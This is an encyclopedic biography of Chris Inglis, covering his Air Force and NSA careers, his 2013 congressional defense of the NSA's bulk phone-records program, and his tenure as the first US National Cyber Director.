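# Chris Inglis: from NSA deputy director to first US National Cyber Director

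## Air Force pilot, computer scientist and NSA official, 1972–2014

John C. "Chris" Inglis, born in Baltimore in 1954, is an American computer scientist and retired Air Force pilot. He was Deputy Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and its highest-ranking civilian, from 2006 to 2014. From 2021 to 2023 he was the first US National Cyber Director, the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. He spent most of his career at the NSA, a secretive agency that intercepts foreign communications, and had to defend it in public after the leaks of 2013. He later helped design the National Cyber Director's office, which is responsible for national cyber defense, before running it.

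### The agency and its civilian deputy

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense and has its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Its two missions are signals intelligence and information assurance. For signals intelligence, NSA staff intercept foreign communications and other electronic signals and write reports on them for the president, the military and other departments. Information assurance means protecting the US government's communications and computers against foreign spies and attackers.

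In an exit interview with NPR in January 2014, published as a transcript by the law and policy website Just Security, Inglis explained how the government directs the NSA's intelligence side. He said other parts of the executive branch send the agency questions, such as what a hostile state intends or what a terrorist group is doing. He put the list at about 1,800 requirements, which filled some 36,000 pages when written out in detail. He also said that NSA officials need explicit authority from a court or the executive branch before acting, and may not infer it. This is an insider's description of how the system should work, and his critics in 2013 did not consider it conclusive.

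A military officer directs the NSA, and the director changes with military assignments. Defense Department rules require the deputy to be a career civilian with signals intelligence experience, so that operations continue smoothly when directors change (NSA, 2000). The director nominates the deputy to the secretary of defense, and the president must approve the choice. The deputy serves as chief operating officer and the director's principal adviser.

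### Engineer and pilot

Inglis finished high school in 1972 and went to the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, where he earned a bachelor's degree in engineering mechanics in 1976. According to the National Guard's *General Officer Biography*, he graduated with distinction and won a Guggenheim fellowship to Columbia University. He completed a master's in mechanical engineering there in 1977. He then trained as a pilot in Arizona and worked as an instructor on the T-37, a small jet trainer. From 1980 he spent two years flying the C-141, a large jet transport, out of McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey.

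He turned to computing during his next posting. In May 1982 he went to the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, where he taught mainly mechanical engineering but also seamanship and navigation. While teaching there, he earned a master's in computer science from Johns Hopkins University (1984). He also won the 1983–84 Clements Award, given annually to the academy's outstanding military teacher. He was chosen from more than 300 officers and was the first winner from outside the Navy and Marine Corps. In 1990 he earned a professional degree in computer science from George Washington University. By then he was working on computer security at the NSA.

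### Two careers at once

In July 1985 Inglis left active duty for the Maryland Air National Guard, a mostly part-time reserve force that answers to the state's governor in peacetime. He started as a co-pilot on the C-130, a propeller-driven transport, at Martin State Airport in Baltimore. The NSA hired him in 1986, and he held both jobs for the next twenty years, rising in each. The NSA's *Biography* (archived January 2009) covers his civilian career year by year, and the Guard's biography covers his military career.

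| Years | Civilian post | Maryland Air National Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1991 | Information security analyst, then manager | C-130 aircraft commander, then instructor |
| 1991–1992 | Visiting professor at West Point | Instructor |
| 1992–1995 | NSA executive development program | Instructor |
| 1995–1996 | Deputy chief, Office of Policy | Instructor; squadron commander from April 1996 |
| 1996–1997 | Senior officer, operations center | Commander, 135th Airlift Squadron |
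| 1998–1999 | Deputy chief, China and Korea | Commander, 175th Operations Group, to April 1999 |
| 1999–2001 | Chief, China and Korea | Director of operations; commander, 135th Airlift Group, from October 2000 |
| 2001–2003 | Deputy director for Analysis and Production | Commander, 135th Airlift Group, to April 2003 |
| 2003–2006 | Liaison officer in London | Chief of staff from May 2003 |

Inglis's workload was probably heaviest between October 2000 and April 2003. During that period he commanded the 135th Airlift Group, which flew the newer C-130J, while at the NSA he ran first the China and Korea office and then a division of signals intelligence. He had become a colonel in March 2000 and was promoted to brigadier general in June 2003. By the end of 2005 he had logged more than 4,500 flying hours.

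His last Guard post is hard to reconcile with his civilian one. His NSA biography places him in London from 2003 to 2006. His Guard biography, current to December 2005, lists him from May 2003 as chief of staff in Baltimore, the principal adviser on a force with an authorized strength of 1,698 people, 17 A-10 attack aircraft and eight C-130Js. A staff job is perhaps easier to do from a distance than a flying command, but neither biography explains how he held both posts. The Guard biography describes him only as a senior executive with the Department of Defense, without naming the NSA.

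Inglis retired from the Guard in 2006 with the Air Force Distinguished Service Medal, according to Military Times. The Maryland wing inactivated his old group after losing its C-27J transports, and some of its airmen moved to a new network warfare squadron, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### From computer security to London

Inglis entered the NSA on its defensive side. According to Federal News Network's *Chris Inglis*, he was a computer scientist at the National Computer Security Center in 1986. The center evaluated computer systems and published criteria for deciding how far a government office could trust a machine with secrets. He stayed in computer security until 1991, moving up from analyst to manager, and then taught computer science for a year at the US Military Academy at West Point, for which the Army gave him a civilian service award. He spent the next three years in a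 development program that rotated future executives through the agency. His tours were in signals intelligence, systems security and planning, so by 1995 he had worked in both of the NSA's missions.

Biographies differ on Inglis's next job. Some list him as deputy chief of an Office of Encryption Policy in 1995–96, while the NSA's own list gives only "Office of Policy." Encryption was certainly an issue at the NSA then, as companies wanted strong encryption to protect their data, while officials worried that it would shut out intelligence agencies and the police. Nextgov's *Former NSA exec Crowell joins Cylink battles on for public private encryption* (1998) recounts how William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director in those years, advised the Clinton administration on encryption policy. The biographies don't describe what Inglis contributed to that debate, if anything.

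In 1996 he moved to the National Security Operations Center, the NSA's watch center, as a senior operations officer. Staff there track the agency's worldwide collection around the clock, and the job gave him experience of what the NSA's *Biography* (2013) calls "time-sensitive operations." The next year he joined the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service.

From 1998 his work was mainly foreign intelligence. He was deputy chief and then chief of the Office of China and Korea, in the directorate that produced signals intelligence. In 2001 he became the Signals Intelligence Directorate's deputy director for Analysis and Production, which writes reports from signals that others intercept. His old China and Korea office came under him there, according to an internal newsletter of April 2003 that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published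 as *New SID Deputy Directorate Leadership Announced* (2018). The newsletter also shows that his departure for London was part of a wider reshuffle in which the directorate had a new chief and second-in-command, and three of its divisions were getting new leaders.

As Special US Liaison Officer in London, Inglis represented the NSA to the British authorities, above all to the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency. The NSA treated this as a very senior post. When Barbara McNamara took it in 2000, she was the fourth former deputy director to do so. Inglis held the post before he became deputy director.

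### Deputy director, 2006–2014

Inglis changed places with William Black, deputy director since 2000. Siobhan Gorman reported in The Baltimore Sun on 31 May 2006 that the NSA's director, Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, had forced Black out of the job. An employee newsletter, published as The Intercept's *Deputy Director of NSA Visits Menwith Hill Station* (2018), gives a gentler account. It describes Black touring an NSA site in England on 25 May, just after the announcement that he would be the next liaison officer in London, and joking with the staff about his plans. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since London was by then a customary next posting for deputies and Alexander could replace Black without pushing him out of the NSA. The newsletter gives no reason for the change, and the August notice of Inglis's appointment does not mention Black.

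In that notice, the NSA (2006) quoted Alexander as saying he chose Inglis for his experience in both information assurance and signals intelligence. It added that his time outside the agency gave him a different perspective. Inglis had been on the staff for twenty years, which made him a more conventional choice than his predecessor, Black, a former employee whom the previous director had brought back. The NSA (2000) had called Black's nomination one of the few from outside the agency. Inglis is the 17th deputy on some lists and the 14th on the NSA's. The difference is three military officers who held the equivalent post as "vice director" between 1952 and 1956, according to the NSA's roster of former deputies.

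The NSA's chief operating officer guides strategy, sets internal policy and is responsible for how the agency runs. INSA's *The Hon. John C. "Chris" Inglis*, a profile from an association of intelligence professionals and contractors, credits him with overseeing the agency's intelligence and cybersecurity operations worldwide. Some of his work was ordinary administration. Inglis told NPR that he and Alexander had stayed on through 2013 partly because automatic federal budget cuts were coming and the Defense Department was considering putting staff on unpaid leave.

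The Defense Department created US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, in 2009, and in 2010 Alexander became its first commander while remaining NSA director. He still held both titles when the NSA (2014) announced Inglis's successor. The two posts were still paired in January 2026, when the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) questioned General Rudd as the nominee to lead both organizations. Inglis was deputy director of the NSA only, and Cyber Command had its own military deputy. With Alexander running a second organization, more of the NSA's daily management presumably fell to Inglis, but this is hard to show. The published description of his duties hardly changed. In 2009 it was to guide "strategies and policies," and by 2013 "operations" had been added.

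Secrecy is the larger difficulty. The biographies establish which offices Inglis held and when, but not what his China and Korea staff found out, which collection programs he backed or opposed, or how he and Alexander divided decisions between them. His Presidential Rank Awards in 2000, 2004 and 2009 are good evidence that his superiors thought highly of him, but they do not show what he did to earn them. The NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* that carry his name help little, because they deal largely with ceremonies and good news, such as museum events, a local employer's prize and a greener visitor center. Any judgment of him as a manager of intelligence therefore rests mostly on the testimony of colleagues and on what the leaks revealed.

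Inglis told NPR that deputies serve about three and a half years on average and that "by rights" he should have left three years earlier. His figure roughly matches the NSA's roster, which lists thirteen deputies in the fifty years before him, an average of nearly four years each, including almost sixteen for Louis Tordella. Nobody since Tordella had served as long as Inglis. Inglis seems to have handed over his duties before he formally retired. Lawfare quoted a report by Shane Harris in Foreign Policy that Inglis had stepped down and would retire at the end of the year, with the agency's executive director, Fran Fleisch, acting in his place. The NSA dated his retirement to January 2014.

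### How many years?

Accounts of Inglis's career do not obviously agree on how long he worked at the NSA. *John C. "Chris" Inglis*, a profile from the National Cryptologic Foundation, a charity whose board he once chaired, lists 28 years at the agency and more than 41 years of federal service. *Chris Inglis*, from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization whose board he joined in 2024, lists 17 years at the agency.

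The dates roughly support 28 years. From 1986 to January 2014 is between 27 and 28 years, depending on the month he started. Seventeen cannot be right as a total, but it matches the period from 1997, when he joined the Senior Executive Service, so somebody may have mistaken his years as a senior executive for his whole time at the agency. A later text from the National Cryptologic Foundation also gives 17, but it uses the same words as MITRE's profile, so it does not independently support that figure. Senator Angus King reversed the usual figures when he introduced Inglis at his 2021 confirmation hearing, crediting him with 30 years in government and 28 in the Air Force. The hearing was printed as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations of Robin Carnahan, Jen Easterly, and John C. Inglis* (2022).

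The 41-year total is correct only if the count begins in 1972, when Inglis became a cadet. Nine years of active duty and 28 at the NSA make 37, and his four years at the Air Force Academy bring the total to 41. His 21 years in the Guard add almost nothing because he served nearly all of them while working for the NSA.

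## Defending the NSA's phone-records program, 2013–2014

Inglis was in his seventh year as deputy director when Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run the NSA's computer systems, gave journalists a large collection of its secret files. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records for three months. The next day The Guardian and The Washington Post described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and stored files from internet companies. Inglis became one of the government's main public witnesses on both programs. He testified to the House Judiciary Committee on 17 July and to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 31 July.

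The two programs ran under different laws, and officials and critics often mixed them up that summer. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government ask a court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The NSA used it to collect American call records in bulk. These records gave the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of each call, but not names or what was said. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers PRISM, lets the NSA read messages and listen to calls. Its targets must be foreigners outside the United States, although the NSA also picks up the communications of Americans in touch with them.

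Senators first wanted to know how the leak had happened. Inglis said the NSA had not yet fired anyone over it and that nobody had offered to resign. He conceded that the agency's internal checks had failed, but said investigators did not yet know where. He had told the House that Snowden took "ruthless advantage" of the part of the network that staff used to share information, and that perhaps hundreds of people had similar administrator permissions.

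### How a query worked

Inglis and three colleagues explained the procedure at the July 17 hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *The Administration’s Use of FISA Authorities* (2013). An analyst started with a phone number that seemed to belong to someone in a foreign terrorist organization and had to write down specific facts supporting the suspicion. Officials called this standard "reasonable, articulable suspicion." One of 22 people at the NSA then had to approve the number.

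The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court set the program's rules and renewed it every 90 days, but no judge looked at individual phone numbers. The court meets in secret and at that time normally heard only the government's side. When Representative Judy Chu objected that the 22 approvers were doing a judge's job, Inglis replied that the court had prescribed the arrangement.

The analyst could then search up to five years of records. The first "hop" listed every number in contact with the approved one. The analyst could extend the search to those numbers' contacts (the second hop) and then to their contacts (the third). Inglis told the House that the court allowed "two or three hops." Benton's *The NSA Admits It Analyzes More People's Data Than Previously Revealed* pointed out that this was new, since officials had previously described the limit as two. Inglis added that in many of the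 FBI's cases the useful connection had appeared at the second hop.

Often the search turned up nothing of interest and the inquiry ended. Otherwise the analyst wrote a report for the FBI, and one of 11 authorized people had to release any results that seemed to concern someone in the United States. The FBI still had only a phone number, so agents had to use a separate legal demand to find out whose it was. To listen to that person's calls, they needed a court order based on probable cause.

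According to Inglis's figures for 2012, the NSA searched on fewer than 300 numbers and sent the FBI 12 reports containing fewer than 500 numbers in all. These figures appear in the written statement that the NSA (2013) prepared for the Senate hearing. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, clarified at the hearing that the first figure counted approved numbers, which analysts could search on more than once. Many people had taken it to mean 300 searches.

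Inglis also told the House that there had been no willful abuse of either program in his time as deputy. That may be true, but it left out the phone-records program's compliance failures. According to Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), a post about a Stanford study of phone records, the NSA failed to meet the suspicion standard for most of the numbers it searched on between 2006 and 2009. In 2009 the surveillance court found that the government had repeatedly misdescribed to it how the NSA was using the data. Nearly all of this happened while Inglis was the agency's chief operating officer. James Cole, the deputy attorney general, told the House that there may have been technical problems "here and there," and Inglis said he agreed.

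### The haystack argument

Inglis's case for collecting everyone's phone records began with a failure before the September 11 attacks. The NSA had intercepted calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker living in California, but it could not tell from its intercepts what his number was or where he was calling from. The phone-records program was supposed to fill that gap by letting an analyst start with one suspicious foreign number and look for any American number that had called it or received a call from it.

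Inglis compared searching the phone records to finding a needle in a haystack, which requires having the haystack first. Patchy records can still produce a useful match, but a search that finds nothing is useful only if the records are nearly complete, because otherwise the relevant call may be missing. The records must also go back some years, since plotters may have spoken long before anyone suspected them.

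This reasoning holds only if the NSA had nearly all the records. The Washington Post reported in February 2014 that the agency was collecting less than 30 percent of Americans' call records because it had not kept up with the growth in cell phone use. If so, an empty search was much weaker evidence than Inglis had suggested to the senators.

Senator Dick Durbin asked whether phone companies could keep the phone records for five years and let the government search them when necessary. Inglis agreed that this was possible. He said it would require a change in the law, which he did not think would be hard, and that the government should pay for it. He was also willing to reconsider the five-year period, because the records might become less useful after two or three years.

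His written statement proposed four tests for any replacement:

- It must protect privacy through controls and accountability.
- Analysts must be able to search quickly enough to help stop an imminent attack.
- The records must be reasonably complete, both across phone companies and over time.
- Analysts must be able to follow up efficiently on any relevant number that a search turns up.

None of these requires the NSA to own the database. At the same hearing, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the agency, defended the existing system more firmly than Inglis, who still worked there. Baker warned that companies would discard the records within months, that nobody could search across all of them at once, and that divorce lawyers would subpoena whatever the companies kept.

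### Few searches, many people

Even with a limit of 300 numbers, each search could reach many other phones. Suppose every phone has 40 contacts and no two phones share any.

| Step | New numbers reached | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | 40 | 40 |
| Second hop | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 1,640 |
| Third hop | 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 | 65,640 |
| Contacts of third-hop numbers | 40 × 40 × 40 × 40 = 2,560,000 | 2,625,640 |

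The press used a much larger figure than 64,000. Newsday's *With 'hops,' NSA gets millions of phone records* reported that a three-hop search could let the government "mine the records of 2.5 million Americans" in pursuit of one suspect. Joyner (2013), in *NSA*, credited the same estimate to Pete Yost of the Associated Press. The estimate is close to 40 to the fourth power, but three hops at 40 contacts each would give 40 to the third power, or 64,000.

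Web Policy plausibly suggests that if analysts pull the full call records of the third-hop numbers, they also see whom those numbers called. About 2.5 million more numbers would then appear at one end of a call, but the NSA would not have their full records. The press figure is therefore defensible as a count of numbers that might appear in a search, but "mine the records" overstates what the NSA would learn about most of them.

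Durbin made a similar calculation at the Senate hearing. He multiplied 2 million phone records per search by 300 and got 600 million for 2012 alone. That is nearly twice the US population, so it can't be a count of separate people. Inglis multiplied three 40s in his reply rather than four, and said that even this was "not typically what takes place." Analysts did not always take the second or third hop. They would leave a number alone if it had a huge list of contacts, because it might belong to a pizza delivery man, but they would go further if it had been in touch with a known terrorist abroad.

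Even if each number had only 40 contacts at each of three hops, 300 searches could reach about 19 million numbers, assuming no overlap. The true figure might be lower, because people who know each other tend to share contacts, or higher, because some numbers connect many strangers. In the Stanford study, only one pair of participants had phoned each other, but so many had called T-Mobile's voicemail number that it linked 17% of participants within two hops, according to emptywheel, a national security blog. NSA technicians could remove such numbers from a search, but Web Policy found nothing in the court's opinions that required them to.

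Inglis was therefore describing the analysts' good judgment, which outsiders could not check. He did not tell the senators how many phone numbers the 2012 searches had returned. The committee later sent him written questions, but his answers are classified and the printed hearing omits them.

### What did the program achieve?

Officials said the two programs together had helped disrupt 54 terrorist events around the world: 13 in the United States, 25 in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa. In his statement, Inglis said Section 702 had provided information used in more than 90 percent of the 54 cases, and Section 215 had made "a contribution" to 12 of the 13 with a US link.

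Patrick Leahy, the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman, had read the classified list of cases and was not convinced. In the committee's *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* (2014), he asked Inglis how many plots the government would have failed to stop "but for" the phone records. Inglis said that counterterrorism did not really work that way, since one tool might give the first tip and others fill in the details. When Leahy pressed him, Inglis agreed that there were not 54 such cases and offered one that "comes close," that of Basaaly Moalin. Later in the hearing, Leahy praised him for being direct and straightforward in both open and secret sessions.

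Officials most often cited a different case. In September 2009 the NSA was using Section 702 to monitor the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him for help with explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi of Denver, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, and gave the NSA his phone number. The NSA searched the phone records and found a number for Adis Medunjanin, an associate in Queens. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin but did not have that number.

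Surveillance under Section 702 uncovered the plot, and phone records collected under Section 215 helped show how closely two of the plotters were connected. That was useful, but it is weak support for collecting everyone's records, because by then the FBI knew who Zazi was and could probably have obtained his call records from his phone company.

Moalin's case fits the haystack argument much better. The FBI had investigated him after an anonymous tip in 2003 and closed the case the next year for lack of evidence. In October 2007 the NSA searched for a Somali number it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab and found that the number had been in contact with one in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin and began a new investigation. A jury later convicted him and three other men of supporting terrorism by sending money to Somalia. Inglis told Durbin that nobody could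 have guessed the San Diego connection beforehand, so nobody could have known to request only Moalin's records.

However, Moalin was not planning an attack on the United States. Inglis described the Somali number as belonging to a group "plotting against the homeland," which made the case sound closer to Zazi's than it was. Marcy Wheeler, who writes emptywheel, objected at once in a post titled *If By “Plots on the Homeland” You Mean “Defense against US-Backed Invaders”*, pointing out that al-Shabaab was fighting a war in Somalia against forces that Washington supported.

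The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, examined the cases with access to classified material. In January 2014 it reported that it could not find any threat to the United States where the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It considered Moalin arguably the only unknown suspect the program had identified, and thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It also rejected the lesson Inglis drew from al-Mihdhar, mainly blaming agencies' failure to share what they already knew. The board voted three to two to recommend ending the program.

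Inglis had answered this kind of criticism about two weeks earlier, in his exit interview with NPR. He conceded that the program had stopped at most one plot, but called it an insurance policy he was not willing to give up. This is a better defense than the 54 events, because a program against rare attacks may go years without catching one and still be worth keeping. But it is worth keeping only if it will work when needed, and the incomplete records made that doubtful. Its one debatable success in seven years, in a case about money, is also some evidence that its value was limited.

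### The end of bulk collection

Inglis was open to changing part of the system. When Senator John Cornyn asked the July witnesses whether the surveillance court should hear an opposing side, Inglis said he was not a lawyer, but that the NSA welcomed hard questions "from an adversarial process" or from the existing one. In the NPR interview he went further and said the agency would welcome a public advocate at the court. James Carr, a former judge of that court, had already made a similar proposal to the senators, under which judges could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance when the government raised a new legal question.

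President Obama announced the first changes on 17 January 2014, the month Inglis retired. He limited searches to two hops and asked that the court, rather than the NSA's 22 approvers, decide which numbers analysts could search on. Bulk collection ended later. Jim Sensenbrenner, who helped write the Patriot Act, had warned Inglis and his colleagues at the House hearing that there were "not the votes" to renew Section 215 unless they changed how they used it. He said Congress had added the word "relevant" to restrict the government, which had instead used it to justify collecting everything.

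In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that Section 215 had never authorized the program. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the following month, and bulk collection stopped that November. Under the new law the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to obtain records within two hops of a suspicious number. The law also let that court call on outside experts to argue for privacy and civil liberties.

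This was roughly the arrangement Inglis had told Durbin was possible, although it did not fully pass his third test. Congress did not require companies to keep their records for five years, so analysts could not count on looking that far back.

A federal appeals court in California did not decide Moalin's appeal until 2020. It ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal and might have been unconstitutional, but it upheld the four convictions because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges, who had read the classified file, added that any different impression officials' public statements may have given of the program's role was inconsistent with the file. They did not name Inglis, but he had presented this case to the Senate as the closest thing to proof that the program was necessary.

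In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records from the replacement program after discovering that phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. It shut the program down in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020. The oversight board reported that year that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had only twice provided information the FBI did not already have.

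## Creating and running the Office of the National Cyber Director, 2019–2023

After leaving the NSA in 2014, Inglis taught and worked with private companies. He returned to government policy in 2019 as a member of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up in the defense act for fiscal year 2019 to devise a strategy against serious cyberattacks. The commission was named after Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which teams of officials argued before President Eisenhower for competing strategies toward the Soviet Union.

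Senator Angus King of Maine and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin led the 14 commissioners. Four members sat in Congress, four held posts in the executive branch, and six, including Inglis, came from outside government.

### Many agencies, no coordinator

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) complained that nobody was responsible for coordinating federal agencies' cybersecurity policies and budgets, so the agencies competed for money and authority and sometimes worked at cross-purposes. CISA helped protect civilian networks, the FBI investigated intrusions, Cyber Command and the NSA worked against foreign hackers, and the White House budget office oversaw the security of agencies' own systems. Other departments looked after particular industries, such as energy.

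The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, had a cybersecurity coordinator on its staff. The post existed only at the president's discretion, and John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished it in 2018. The commissioners wanted Congress to create a National Cyber Director by law, with a staff and Senate confirmation. They also considered a new cabinet department for cybersecurity, but decided that it would take too long to build and that strengthening CISA would be better.

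Inglis's own part in this is hard to separate from the group's. King, who sat next to him at most meetings, later praised his "quiet but persuasive leadership style," though he was introducing Inglis as a nominee at the time. Inglis's August 2020 testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee is better evidence, because he devoted his opening statement to the proposed national cyber director (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-458*).

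He conceded that adding another player to already complex operations "could be a concern." In response, he compared the post to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who checks that military commanders' tasks fit the national strategy but does not command their forces. The comparison is useful, but it makes the job sound easier than it is. The chairman works beside a secretary of defense who can order the commanders to comply, whereas only the president has authority over all the departments a cyber director has to persuade.

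### What Congress gave the director

King, Gallagher and Inglis (2020) described the post in detail in their written testimony for the same hearing, *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. By then the House had included the position in its version of the annual defense bill, while the Senate version called only for an independent study of the idea. Congress enacted the final bill over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Section 1752, now in the U.S. Code as *National Cyber Director*, created the post but gave it less power than the commissioners had wanted.

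| Subject | Proposal in 2020 | Section 1752 |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Lead its development | Advise on its development and lead the coordination of its implementation |
| Agency budgets | Certify whether each one fits the strategy | Review them and advise agency heads whether they fit |
| Cabinet-level meetings | Convene them, if the national security or economic adviser agrees | No power to convene them |
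| Major cyberattacks | Coordinate the federal response | Coordinate response planning, with priorities and plans subject to the president's approval |
| Military and intelligence operations | Receive information about them | No power to direct or interfere with them |
| Staff | About 50, later raised to 75–100 | Up to 75 people hired outside the usual civil service rules |

The director's budget power shrank most. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's March 2020 proposal would have required the White House budget office to get the director's agreement before making any significant change to an agency's cybersecurity budget. Under Section 1752, the director can advise agency heads, but they don't have to follow the advice. Agencies also kept all their existing authority, and the director may not direct criminal investigations or diplomacy.

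DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, concluded that the director had no significant legal authority independent of the president. But because the post requires Senate confirmation, the president can delegate some of his powers to the director, such as approving plans for responding to cyberattacks or requiring companies to report foreign attacks. The president could also take someone else's advice or leave the post empty.

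This weakened one of the main arguments for the post. King and colleagues had said that a Senate-confirmed director would give Congress someone to hold responsible for failures. DeBacker expected the executive branch to resist congressional inquiries into the office, much as it resists inquiries into other White House advisers.

### The coach and the quarterback

President Biden announced Inglis's nomination in April 2021. Inglis had his confirmation hearing on 10 June, about a month after criminals forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast. Jen Easterly, another former NSA official and the nominee to run CISA, testified beside him.

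Gary Peters, the chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, asked how the jobs of National Cyber Director and CISA director would differ. Inglis said his job was to create "coherence, unity of effort, unity of purpose" among agencies that were already capable. He said an adversary should find that "you have to beat all of us to beat one of us." Easterly compared CISA to a quarterback, who runs the plays, and the National Cyber Director to the coach.

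Rob Portman, the committee's senior Republican, was not satisfied and pointed out that the government's chief information security officer and a deputy national security adviser also had coordinating duties. He asked what role each played. "If everyone is in charge, no one is in charge," he said. Inglis promised to help sort out the overlaps but did not say which official would prevail in a dispute.

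Senator Josh Hawley asked Inglis whether operators of critical infrastructure should face mandatory standards. Inglis said standards could come from companies' enlightened self-interest, market forces or government rules, and that the first two were apparently not working. He still preferred market forces in general, but thought some services were too important to leave to them.

Senator Jon Ossoff brought up the NSA's phone-records program. Inglis did not expect to take part in surveillance decisions in the new job. He said the country had decided, with hindsight, that the program was "no longer necessary and, therefore, no longer appropriate." He had wanted to keep it in 2014 but now accepted the decision to end it, though he still defended the privacy controls under which he had run it.

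### Setting up the office

The Senate confirmed Inglis on 17 June 2021, and he took office in July. His office had no appropriation of its own until November, when Congress included $21 million for it in an infrastructure law. This money was to last until the end of September 2022.

Hiring the staff Inglis needed to check other agencies' work took longer. In October 2021 he expected to have 75 to 80 people eventually. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges* that the office had about 55 employees in August 2022, more than a year after his confirmation, and hoped to reach around 75 by the end of September.

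One appointment partly made up for Inglis's weak budget powers. In October 2021 Chris DeRusha, the federal chief information security officer, also became Inglis's deputy for federal cybersecurity. He kept his existing job in the White House budget office, where he oversaw the security of civilian agencies' systems, so Inglis gained a senior deputy inside the office that draws up the president's budget. The day after the appointment, in *A Conversation with Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger* (2021), held at the Washington research institute CSIS, Inglis said the arrangement did not put DeRusha's powers under his own control but would stop the two offices from giving agencies conflicting guidance.

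On the day of that event, the Office of the National Cyber Director published *A Strategic Intent Statement*, which set four goals for the office: to make federal policy more coherent, improve cooperation with companies, match agencies' spending to their cybersecurity aims, and increase resilience. The document listed seven areas of work, from budget reviews to training, but no deadlines or measurable targets, so it was more useful as an argument about who should bear the burden of security than as a plan.

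### Moving the burden off users

Inglis's staff argued that responsibility for cyber risk had fallen on individuals, small businesses and local governments, the groups least able to handle it. One employee who clicked on the wrong link could put a service used by millions at risk. Telling everyone to use password managers would help, but it could not fix systems whose makers had neglected security. The Office of the National Cyber Director compared this to asking households to solve climate change by cutting their own emissions.

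In February 2022 Inglis and Harry Krejsa, a member of his staff, developed the idea in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The Cyber Social Contract*. They wanted companies to invest more in long-term security and carry more of the burden of defense. In return, the government would share better threat information sooner and treat industry as a partner. Their precedents included the food and drug law of 1906 and the Clean Air Act, both of which Congress passed after new industries had created risks that individuals could not manage alone. The essay mostly stated principles and did not specify how much each kind of company should pay.

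The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2 March 2023 was more concrete. It called for shifting responsibility to the organizations best placed to reduce risk, especially software makers and the large operators of digital systems and critical infrastructure, and for changing incentives to favor long-term investment in security.

The economic reasoning was that a software company saves money by releasing a product quickly with weak security, while customers bear most of the cost if hackers exploit it. Customers usually cannot inspect the code and may have accepted a contract in which the company disclaims liability. The company therefore has too little reason to fix the problem, even when it could do so far more cheaply than thousands of customers could protect themselves.

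The administration proposed to work with Congress on a law that would make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Companies that followed recognized practices for secure development would get some legal protection, since no one can write perfect software. Volunteer developers of open-source components used in companies' products would not be liable. The administration also wanted minimum security requirements for critical infrastructure, using existing powers where possible and asking Congress for any others it needed.

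Inglis can take considerable credit for the strategy's direction and for much of the work on it, though its final wording needed agreement across the administration. Its central idea had been in his office's first major public document, and GAO had reported that work on the strategy was well under way in August 2022, when he was in charge. He left about two weeks before the White House released it, and Kemba Walden, his former deputy, was acting director when it came out.

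Others shared the idea. The Solarium Commission had recommended in 2020 that companies be liable for damage from known flaws they had failed to patch. At the CSIS event, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said accountability had shifted "way too far to the user of tech."

Putting the strategy into practice proved harder. Congress did not pass a software liability law while Biden was in office. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement in October 2023 after several states and water associations sued. Coordination went better. In July 2023 Inglis's former office published a plan that gave each initiative a responsible agency and a deadline, the kind of clarity he had asked for.

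### Two cyber offices in one White House

The main reason to doubt that the government needed a National Cyber Director was that Neuberger was already in charge of cyber policy on the NSC staff. Biden had appointed her in January 2021, before there was a director. By the time Inglis arrived, she had led the response to SolarWinds, a Russian espionage operation that used a software company's updates to get into federal networks. She had also worked on Biden's May 2021 order on federal cybersecurity, which left the director's role to be defined later.

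At the CSIS event, Inglis addressed the overlap by saying his role had to be "complementary" to Neuberger's. He said the better question was "who's accountable for what, under what circumstances, and for what purposes," and that it made little sense to ask who was in charge of cybersecurity as a whole. He thought the NSC should coordinate diplomacy, sanctions, military power and other tools that could affect cyberspace from outside. His office would make the systems themselves more resilient and check whether agencies were using their money and authority well.

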